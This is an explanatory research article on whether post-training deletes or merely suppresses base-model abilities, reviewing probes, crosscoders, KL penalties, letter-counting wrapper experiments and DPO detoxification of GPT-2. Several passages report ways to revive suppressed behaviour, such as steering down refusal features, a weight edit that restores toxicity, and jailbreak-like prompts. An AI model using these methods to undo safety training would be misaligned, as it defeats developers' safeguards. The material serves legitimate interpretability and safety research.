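# Measuring what post-training removes from a base language model

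## What post-training could remove, and how two models are compared

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into a tuned model, such as a chat assistant or a model that reasons at length before it answers. The change in behaviour is easy to see, but it is much harder to establish what changed inside the network, because post-training may have deleted parts of the base model's computation, cut them off from the output or left them in place.

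*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a base model and a post-trained model the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues like a scraped web page, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Some computation in the base model produces the web-page filler, which the tuned model no longer outputs.

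Post-training today usually combines several kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but switches the data to carefully chosen questions and answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to make reasoning models, scores answers by checking them, for example by testing whether a mathematical result is correct. Post-training can take far less compute than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours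 on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the base, though the share of compute that goes to post-training has since grown.

### Activations, features and probes

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the temporary vectors of numbers that each layer computes, one for every token in the input, and passes to the next layer.

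Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space of vectors, and a network can hold more of these directions than it has neurons because the directions can overlap. Researchers recover them by training a dictionary method, most often a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. These learned directions are called features, and researchers name each one after the inputs that activate it. A crosscoder is a dictionary method trained on two models' activations together.

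A linear probe is simpler. Researchers collect activations from inputs with a known property, such as sentences with singular or plural subjects, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the property in an easily readable form, but this does not show that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019 and add that researchers must still be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

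### Unchanged, reused, suppressed or removed

A base model might have a mechanism that recognises web-page boilerplate and raises the probability of dates and metadata. Post-training could leave this mechanism unchanged, so that the same inputs activate it and it has the same effect on the output. It could also repurpose the mechanism, which would still recognise boilerplate but now help the model skip it when a user pastes in a page to summarise. It could suppress the mechanism, so that the mechanism or the information behind it remains in the network but no longer affects the output. Or it could remove the mechanism, and the model would have to learn it again. Suppression and removal look the same in the model's answers, because the unwanted dates and metadata disappear in both cases.

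An experiment with an artificial language shows both in one network. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on a grammar in which a hidden symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of which expands into another pair, through four levels to sixteen visible tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six, without penalising the other three.

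The share of deleted expansions in the model's own output fell quickly from about one half to almost nothing. To test whether the model still represented them internally, the researchers swapped a permitted expansion in the context for a deleted one with the same meaning and measured how similar the model's activations stayed. The similarity remained close to 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps. For about as long, the model also kept using deleted expansions in the context to predict what followed. Then both declined, so the representation was lost long after the output was suppressed. The time to suppression grew with the inverse of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the time to loss with its inverse square, so halving the rate doubles the first and quadruples the second. A transformer that the team pretrained on bilingual text and fine-tuned on one language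 showed a similar gap. These experiments used small models and plain supervised fine-tuning, and the step counts cannot be carried over to commercial systems. The order of events is more useful, because it means that whether post-training has removed something or only suppressed it can depend on how long the training ran.

Probes and similarity scores show that information is present in a model. To find out whether that information can still affect the model's output, researchers intervene on activations. In activation patching, they run the model on one input while overwriting chosen activations with values from another run. If the right answer returns, the patched part was sufficient for it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this method to locate the parts of a model that solve a task. Researchers can also patch between two models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning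 Signal* (2026) copied activations from a fine-tuned model into its base on a task about months, and 16 directions were enough to recover about 91–94% of the fine-tuned performance. The base model's later layers could evidently already turn that signal into correct answers. Patching from the base into the tuned model would help locate what post-training removed. If the old behaviour returns, everything downstream of the patch has survived, and any loss is upstream.

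Steering is a related method in which researchers turn a single feature up or down while the model writes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports two contrasting results. When researchers turned down a "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. This is the result we would expect if post-training had suppressed the ability rather than removed it. When they turned down a copyright-refusal feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the model attempted song lyrics it would otherwise have refused to write, but soon began making them up. The test cannot show whether the model had lost the lyrics or never learned them.

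Another approach is to train the behaviour back and count the steps. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to suppress a planted secret. Direct training on the secret restored it to over 90% probability in one to three steps, depending on which part they had edited, and a probe could read the secret perfectly throughout. The probe result is the better evidence here, because even the unedited model needed two steps and a network that never held a short secret might also learn it quickly. Relearning speed is most informative when compared with that of a control model that never had the material. Barez and colleagues describe models that could serve as controls, whose developers filtered proxies for biohazardous knowledge out of the pretraining text. Adversarial fine-tuning then produced the unwanted capability only with difficulty. The survey adds that unlearning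 after pretraining may suppress the behaviour but leave the knowledge.

### Levels of comparison

Researchers use the term "model diffing" for comparing two models' internals, after the diff tools programmers use to review only the changed lines of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Evan Hubinger gave an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). He described a systematic way to find how models differ in terms of high-level concepts, which might let an overseer follow a model through training. Olah, who led the Clarity team, commented that the post was a pretty accurate description of his views.

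The simplest way to compare two models is by their outputs, using benchmark scores or finer methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) over many contexts and ranks the tokens most important to the fine-tuned model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a language model to describe behavioural differences in words and found that this performed about as well as a method built on features. That is a fair argument for comparing only outputs when the goal is to learn how behaviour changed. But comparing outputs does not help distinguish suppression from removal, because both can yield identical outputs on every prompt that researchers try.

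Two models' weights can easily be compared exactly by subtraction, but the difference is hard to interpret. Different weights can implement the same function, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a large difference may have no effect on behaviour. Even a small change may switch a behaviour off if it is in the right place.

Activations come closer to what the model computes. Lindsey and colleagues review many measures that score the similarity of whole representations, but a single score will hardly change if the lost mechanism took up only a few directions. Average differences in activations have another weakness, because the last and narrowest stage of training can dominate them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared base models with chat models that had undergone a further, narrow round of training. The narrow round was still detectable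 in the average difference, even though that difference also included all of the chat training.

A feature-level comparison is attractive because each difference comes with a readable concept. However, the dictionary is a trained approximation and makes mistakes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, find that existing crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning is narrow, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that a crosscoder can assign a concept to only one model when both have it. The volume of results is also a problem. Anthropic notes that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which perhaps a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks.

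### KL divergence and the KL penalty

The usual single number for how far apart two models' outputs lie is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every token x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For language models, researchers compute it for the next token at each position and average over a chosen set of texts.

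KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(base‖tuned) weights each log ratio by the base model's probability, so it is large when the tuned model rarely does something the base model did often. KL(tuned‖base) weights by the tuned model's probability, so it is large when the tuned model often does something the base model rarely did.

Reinforcement learning commonly includes a penalty of this second form, with a frozen reference model in the place of the base. In Lambert's formulation, training looks for the model π that maximises

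E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that π generates, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training code normally estimates the KL term from these sampled responses by taking each response's log-probability under π and subtracting its log-probability under π_ref.

The KL penalty most often uses the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference, so it need not keep the trained model close to the base model. It applies only to the training prompts and the responses the model samples, so the trained model can diverge from the reference on other text without increasing the penalty. The objective also doesn't refer to weights or activations. Two networks can compute nearly the same probabilities in different ways, and there is a proof that a small KL divergence does not guarantee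 similar representations.

Even on outputs, a small value can hide a large change. Suppose that in some context the base model gives a token probability 0.001, the tuned model gives it 0.000001, and the other tokens share the remainder in the same proportions as before. Then

KL(base‖tuned) = 0.001 · ln(1000) + 0.999 · ln(0.999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.0059 nats

KL(tuned‖base) = 0.000001 · ln(0.001) + 0.999999 · ln(0.999999 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0010 nats.

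Both KL values are tiny even though the token has become a thousand times rarer. If the tuned model's probability fell to zero, KL(tuned‖base) would still be about 0.0010. KL(base‖tuned) has no upper limit, but it grows slowly and is still only about 0.020 when the tuned model's probability is one in a trillion. Sampling makes the penalty even less sensitive to the change, since the tuned model would produce the token about once in a million draws. If that token usually begins an insult or a line of web-page filler, the behaviour almost never appears in the output, and the KL value is the same whether the mechanism behind it is intact or gone.

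Lambert also derives the model that best satisfies the penalised objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal solution reweights the reference model's responses, and with finite rewards it never takes a possible response to exactly zero. The reweighting can be severe, though. To become a thousand times rarer relative to its alternatives, a response needs a reward only 6.9β lower, which is 0.69 when β is 0.1.

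### Stripped out or conserved

The question matters in practice because developers rely on post-training to stop unwanted behaviour. If post-training has only suppressed a dangerous ability, further training or a suitable intervention may bring it back. For a useful ability, suppression is better than removal because the ability may still be recoverable.

Some argue that training removes computation that no longer improves the training score. On this view, nothing would maintain such a mechanism, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights toward zero, should wear it away. Experiments on tiny networks that learn modular arithmetic support this view. Barez and colleagues describe in their survey how such a network first memorises its examples, then gradually builds a general algorithm and afterwards sheds the memorising components. One explanation is that the two circuits differ in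 efficiency under weight decay. The researchers caution that these experiments differ from language-model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that studies have not shown that the experiments' quantitative conclusions transfer to pretraining.

Others expect post-training to preserve most of what pretraining built, with the KL penalty as a safeguard. This fits Lambert's "elicitation" account, in which post-training amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. He thinks the account probably holds only for lighter recipes, not for the compute-intensive training of frontier models. According to Minder and colleagues, earlier studies have hypothesised that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing capabilities, but conclusive evidence is still missing.

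Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments do not fully support either side. Weight decay hastened the loss of representations, as the cost argument predicts, but the underlying cause was noise that accumulated over many updates, which can happen without any pressure against the mechanism. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss. This is not evidence that a KL penalty would protect the same representations, because a KL penalty acts on outputs rather than parameters.

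## Small models whose original algorithm is known

It is hard to tell whether post-training has removed an algorithm from a large base model, because nobody has a full list of the algorithms inside it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by giving small models a known capability, fine-tuning them on another task and checking what remained of the original capability. They considered whether fine-tuning might delete the old capability, amplify a competing one, or add a small transformation that changes the old capability's output.

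Under one definition, a model has a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the correct answer for every input that requires that capability. A model can therefore keep a capability that never shows in its answers. This definition has the same weakness as linear probes, which is that the readout can find an answer that later layers don't use.

### Compiled and trained models

Some of the models came from Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program counted how often the letter a occurs in a string, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b. Another returned the fifth-largest letter, and they fine-tuned that model to return a letter of a different rank. Because the researchers had chosen the program, they knew what each layer should do. In the counting model, every token attends to the a's, meaning it draws information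 from their positions.

Compiled weights are unusually sparse, and the researchers had to add a little noise to stabilise fine-tuning. They also trained a more ordinary transformer, with about 3 million parameters in six blocks, on strings from a random grammar similar to the one Luo and colleagues used. Tokens at the start of each string specify one of five kinds of task, such as counting a given letter over the last 40 positions. The researchers pretrained the model on all five kinds, then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps only on counting the letter b.

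They fine-tuned at learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, compared with a pretraining peak of 10⁻³. They also varied how often b was the letter to count in the relevant pretraining examples, from 0.1% in one condition to 30% in another. In some or all of the fine-tuning data, they planted a shortcut by making the number of b's exactly one more than the number of a's, so that a model that could already count a's only had to add one.

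Jain and colleagues call an old capability strongly relevant if a small transformation of it solves the new task in general, and weakly relevant if the transformation works only on the fine-tuning examples. A model that has barely practised counting *b* has only a weakly relevant capability. The table gives accuracies after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The scores for counting *a* are from strings without the shortcut.

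| Share of b in pretraining | Shortcut in fine-tuning data | Counting a | Counting b, no shortcut in test | Counting b, shortcut in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | never | 10.2% | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| 0.1% | always | 17.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | never | 97.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| 30% | always | 41.2% | 19.6% | 100% |

Every model counted a's almost perfectly before fine-tuning. The model in the second row evidently relies on the shortcut, since it is right on all the test strings where the shortcut works and only those. Judged by its answers alone, it has also lost most of its ability to count a's.

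### The wrapper hypothesis and its tests

If f(x) is the number of a's in a string x, a model that uses the shortcut computes g(f(x)), where g adds one. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper, meaning a minimal transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an intact capability. They could often trace the wrapper to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network. If g is only a wrapper, disabling it should bring back f.

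To find the wrapper, the researchers ran the fine-tuned model on the old task and computed the gradient of its loss L with respect to each weight w. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so deleting the weights with the largest values of w · ∂L/∂w should help the old task most. They zeroed the highest-scoring weights in a single step, without retraining. They deleted whole neurons (rows of a weight matrix) in the trained transformers and could delete individual weights in the compiled ones.

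When b had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning rate was small, deleting 5–15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's, and its score on the new task fell correspondingly. In a compiled model, deleting one weight raised accuracy on counting a's by over 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut. The pruned model still gave a range of counts, so the gain did not come from repeating one common answer.

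However, deleting weights can produce new behaviour. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, matched full fine-tuning by training a mask that zeroed fewer than 0.05% of a large language model's weights. The 15 neurons in Jain and colleagues' transformer amount to a larger share, at least 2,880 weights or about 0.1% of the total, so the small number of deletions doesn't prove that the ability was already there. The single-weight result is more convincing, because deleting one weight is unlikely to create a counting algorithm. A useful control would be to prune a model that had never learned to count a's.

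The researchers also trained a linear probe after each block to read the number of a's at the position where the model gives its answer. In most conditions, the probe's accuracy varied across blocks much as it did in the base model, but it dropped when b had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning learning rate was 10⁻⁵. The probe was more accurate when the shortcut appeared more often in the fine-tuning data, as expected, since a model that adds one to the number of a's still needs that number. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the probe could generally still read the count, but when b had been rare in pretraining, the model learned the new task poorly, reaching 51.8% without the shortcut.

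The researchers also tried reverse fine-tuning, retraining the model on its old task at a lower learning rate than they had used for fine-tuning. Their control was a model that had learned to count b in pretraining and had to learn to count a.

- When b had been common in pretraining, the fine-tuned models recovered in 100–1,000 steps.
- When b had been rare, they needed about 3,000.
- The control needed 4,500, and got there only at the larger of two learning rates.

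The advantage over the control is therefore modest in the case where the old ability had most clearly disappeared from the model's answers.

Two further experiments strengthen the case for suppression. One tried to remove the capability on purpose by training the model to give the number of b's when prompted for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct count about as efficiently as before, and in most conditions a probe could still read the number of a's, even though the model had no obvious use for it.

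In the other experiment, three tokens stood for the same counting task, and fine-tuning used only one of them. After fine-tuning, the model could no longer count a's when given that token, but it counted them perfectly when given either of the other two, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. The researchers compare this to jailbreaking, in which an unusual prompt gets a model to do something its training was meant to prevent.

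### When fine-tuning damages the old algorithm

Higher learning rates did cause damage. After fine-tuning at 10⁻² without the shortcut, the compiled counting model attended to b's as well as a's, and reverse fine-tuning at only 10⁻⁴ recovered the old capability. Fine-tuning at 10⁻¹ distorted the original attention pattern, and reverse fine-tuning at 10⁻³ did not restore the capability. When the shortcut was always present, however, the model still attended to the a's after fine-tuning at 10⁻¹.

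The other compiled program sorts the letters in one block and reads off the required rank in a later one. Fine-tuning at 10⁻⁴ without the shortcut changed the reading step but not the sorting, and the model reached 91.1% accuracy on the new rank. At 10⁻³, fine-tuning damaged the sorting, and accuracy was only 28.5%. At 10⁻¹, the sorting was also distorted, but the model reached 99.3%, presumably because it had found another way to solve the task. The models trained at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ would both look successful on a benchmark, but only the one trained at 10⁻⁴ still contains the original sorting algorithm.

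Probing and reverse fine-tuning can lead to different conclusions about damage. In the trained transformers, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ made it harder for a probe to read the number of a's, especially when b had been rare in pretraining. Yet reverse fine-tuning revived the counting ability, even at a small learning rate. Some of the counting mechanism may have remained in a form that a linear probe does not detect.

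The grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest why the learning rate has such an effect. A higher rate sped up the loss of representations even more than it sped up suppression. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how weights move. At a learning rate η, a consistent push moves a weight by about ηt after t steps, whereas random pushes that partly cancel move it by about η√t. Jain and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so their higher rates may have carried some models into the stage where representations are lost. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different tasks and training settings.

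### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and reverse fine-tuning on 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories. The training data, TinyStories-Instruct, labels stories with features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. They tried three ways of training the models to stop writing twists. The simplest removed all twist stories from the fine-tuning data. A variant also relabelled foreshadowing as a twist, and another took stories without a twist and added an instruction to write one. The control was a model that had never seen twist stories in pretraining. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier with 92% accuracy judged whether each generated story had a twist.

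Filtering alone still left twists in 44% or 69% of stories, depending on the learning rate. Adding the misleading instruction cut the share to 12%, the same as for the control, so these models offer the fairest comparison. After 30 steps of retraining on twist stories, they produced twists in 56% and 44% of stories at the two learning rates, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they produced twists in 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had reached 81% and these models no longer had an advantage.

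These percentages are noisy. For example, one relabelled model fell from 88% to 50% between 30 and 300 steps. The loss on twist stories is firmer evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30–300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes could also still detect whether a story contained a twist, though slightly less accurately. However, the probes measure recognition, and the fine-tuning was meant to stop the models from writing twists. A model could still recognise twists after losing some of its ability to write them.

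### From counting letters to large models

Letter counting is a favourable case for the wrapper hypothesis. The researchers designed the shortcut so that adding one would solve the new task, and each fine-tuning run taught a single narrow skill. Post-training a large model changes many behaviours at once and often includes reinforcement learning. Even a smaller natural model, such as GPT-2 trained with DPO to avoid toxic text, has no original program to check against. The 2023 results show that fine-tuning can hide an intact algorithm, but not how often this happens in commercial post-training.

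Later work has confirmed that a steep fall in performance need not mean that knowledge is gone. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on facts that this retraining could not have taught it. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of training on the new task. This is better evidence that the knowledge survived than relearning speed alone, since a model that lacked the tested facts would have scored close to zero.

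Luo and colleagues retrained their fine-tuned models on the full grammar and timed the return of the deleted expansions. Relearning took longer after more fine-tuning, even while a probe could still read the underlying symbols almost perfectly, because fine-tuning had kept lowering the probability of the deleted expansions. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning was always slower than learning from scratch. At the higher levels it was much faster at first, but most of this advantage disappeared once the representations had decayed. These timings come from a single run, but they suggest that slow relearning is weak evidence of removal. The same caution applies to retraining tests of unlearned models.

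Suppression can also take forms other than a wrapper in a few neurons. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered, and later eroded. The recovery cannot be ordinary relearning, because the model never trained on A again.

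They explain this with a simplified memory in which each fact i has a key vector

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i,

where μ is common to all facts, e_i is specific to one and α sets how much they share. If δ̄ is the average error gradient on the new facts, the internal state h of every old fact moves at a rate of approximately −α · δ̄. This is the same for all of them, so the old facts shift together and the differences between them survive. The shift favours the new answers and hides the old ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the network's normalisation, which fixes the overall size of each state, makes the shift a hindrance, and training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact continue to build up and cause the permanent loss.

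Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. These results support the idea that a simple change can hide intact knowledge. The change acts on all the old facts at once, so a search for a few removable neurons might miss it.

Evidence from larger models and more realistic training is less direct. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed Pythia-1.4B, a pretrained language model, as it learned five mathematical tasks. On most tasks, the researchers found circuits, or small subnetworks, that reproduced over 80% of the model's behaviour both before and during fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the circuits stayed the same, and the study examined tasks the model was learning rather than abilities it had stopped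 using. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer particular code formatting. They saw suppression come before the loss of representations only in limited cases.

Measurements of broader post-training are mainly behavioural. *CapTrack* (2026) compared several model families and training methods and found that instruction fine-tuning caused substantially more forgetting than preference optimisation, and that DPO could partly reverse earlier losses. This recovery would be easier to explain if the abilities had been suppressed, but behavioural scores cannot rule out that DPO taught some of them again.

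## GPT-2 trained with DPO to avoid toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a model's weights and activations to try to determine whether preference training had removed an unwanted ability or only suppressed it. They studied GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter base model from 2019 that continues some prompts with insults and obscenities, and trained it with DPO to avoid doing so. They first had to find the computation that makes GPT-2 produce toxic text.

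### How DPO works

DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Developers who fit a reward model r to such pairs usually assume that the probability of someone preferring y_w is

σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from the formula for π*, the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

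r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, and DPO trains the model π to minimise

L = −E[ ln σ( β · ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

The reference model π_ref stays frozen. Training usually begins with π equal to π_ref, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model's odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one rise above the reference's odds. With β at 0.1, an increase of 10 nats in these log odds lowers the loss to about 0.31 and the weight on that pair's gradient from 0.50 to 0.27. At 50 nats the weight is below 0.01, and the pair has almost no further effect. With a larger β, the weight shrinks after a smaller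 increase.

DPO restrains the model less than its derivation might suggest. The loss has no separate KL term and is computed only on the answers in the dataset. It also depends only on the difference between the two answers' log ratios, so both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes this side effect, in which the margin grows while the preferred answer loses probability.

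Lee and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and used the original GPT-2 as the reference model, so here the reference and base models are the same.

### Finding the toxic vectors

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and keeps a running vector for each token, known as the residual stream, to which every layer adds. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block with 4,096 neurons. Each neuron i has a key vector k_i, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream x, and a value vector v_i, which it adds in proportion to that response:

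MLP(x) = Σ m_i · v_i, with m_i = GeLU(k_i · x).

GeLU is a smooth function that passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. The model scores each token by comparing the residual stream with that token's embedding, so researchers can compare a single value vector with the embeddings in the same way and list the tokens it promotes.

To find the relevant neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on a dataset of 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Its input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out validation comments. They then kept the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One vector in layer 19 promotes obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant",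 and others promote sexual terms.

The researchers tested these directions by subtracting them from the last layer while the model generated text. They used 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations and scored the results with Perspective API, an automated service. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe direction, and to 0.305 when they subtracted the single vector from layer 19. This confirms that the directions can control toxic output, but it doesn't show how much GPT-2 normally relies on those neurons, since subtracting a direction that promotes swear words should reduce swearing whichever neurons cause it.

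For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, generated by always taking the most likely token. They produced the rejected one by steering the model's activations toward the toxicity probe during generation. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Because the preferred text was what GPT-2 would have written anyway, the task required little change beyond the drop in toxicity, so the rest of the model was more likely to stay intact.

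### An offset across many layers

After DPO, toxicity on the same prompts was 0.208, slightly lower than after any of the subtractions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.34. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the loss rose by about 0.073 nats per token. If GPT-2 itself had written the text, this increase would be an estimate of KL(base‖tuned). For human-written text it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the two models' predictions stayed fairly close on ordinary prose. Lee and colleagues do not report the KL divergence.

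The toxic words also stayed near the top of the model's predictions. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original GPT-2's most likely next token was an obscenity. The trained model's was "work", but the obscenity still ranked third.

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001. This was also true of the toxic value vectors and their key vectors. However, a vector can change by about 14% of its length at right angles to its original direction and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Training on 6,000 pairs in batches of four made only about 1,500 updates, each small because the learning rate was 10⁻⁶. A longer or more aggressive run might have changed the weights more.

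DPO did reduce the average activations of the neurons with the most toxic vectors on the test prompts. A neuron responds when the residual stream lies in a region that its key vector picks out, and after DPO the residual stream tended to miss those regions. At layer 19, the difference between the residual streams of the original and DPO-trained models pointed in a consistent direction across prompts. Lee and colleagues call this difference an offset and conclude that it shifts the activations past the regions that trigger toxic vectors.

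To trace the offset, they compared its direction with the changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. They were surprised to find that most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction. These changes can still produce the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given token, and with GeLU an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation. Multiplying a change in the opposite direction by a negative activation gives a small shift along the offset. For example, an activation of −0.1 and a change of −0.01 along the offset contribute +0.001. More than 70,000 neurons come before layer 19, so these contributions can add up to a meaningful shift without any single weight having to change much.

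Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect with a small direct edit to the trained model and no further training. Toxicity returned to 0.458, close to the original GPT-2's 0.453, and perplexity stayed almost the same at 23.30. This is stronger evidence for suppression than fast relearning would be, because the edit contained no toxic text, so the model must still have held the information about which toxic words to use and when. Applying the same edit to the original GPT-2 would have been a useful control. If its toxicity had risen well above 0.453, the edit would be amplifying toxicity, and the return to near the old level would be a coincidence, though even amplification would require toxic vectors that still worked.

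The surviving value vectors help the model write toxic text, which is different from recognising it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tests whether probes can still read toxicity from the activations after DPO. When a probe chose the preferred answers, probes still separated toxic from non-toxic text with scores of 0.93–0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Toxicity fell further when an ordinary text classifier chose them, but that training didn't reward the model for keeping its representation of toxicity readable. A successful DPO run could therefore leave the toxic vectors in place and still make toxicity harder to monitor.

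Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL restraint explains why the changes were so small and widely spread. They contrast their result with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in later layers after fine-tuning without such a restraint. The comparison is suggestive, but the two studies also differ in model, task, learning rate and training objective, and neither varied the restraint alone. Research on sparse weight updates in reinforcement learning is more directly relevant to this conjecture.

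### A smaller role for the toxic vectors

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested how much of the drop in toxicity comes from lower activations in toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three newer base models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. Then, in each base model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO works mainly by lowering these activations, this patch should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

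It reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

| Base model | No change | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
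| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron added to the residual stream along the direction of a toxicity probe. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons added less, and the others added more. The fall in toxicity was the net result of very many small changes.

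The neurons that added less toxicity after DPO fall into four groups, depending on whether their value vectors point toward or away from the probe direction and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing toward toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away from it. Lee and colleagues' account covers only the group that points toward toxicity and had positive activations.

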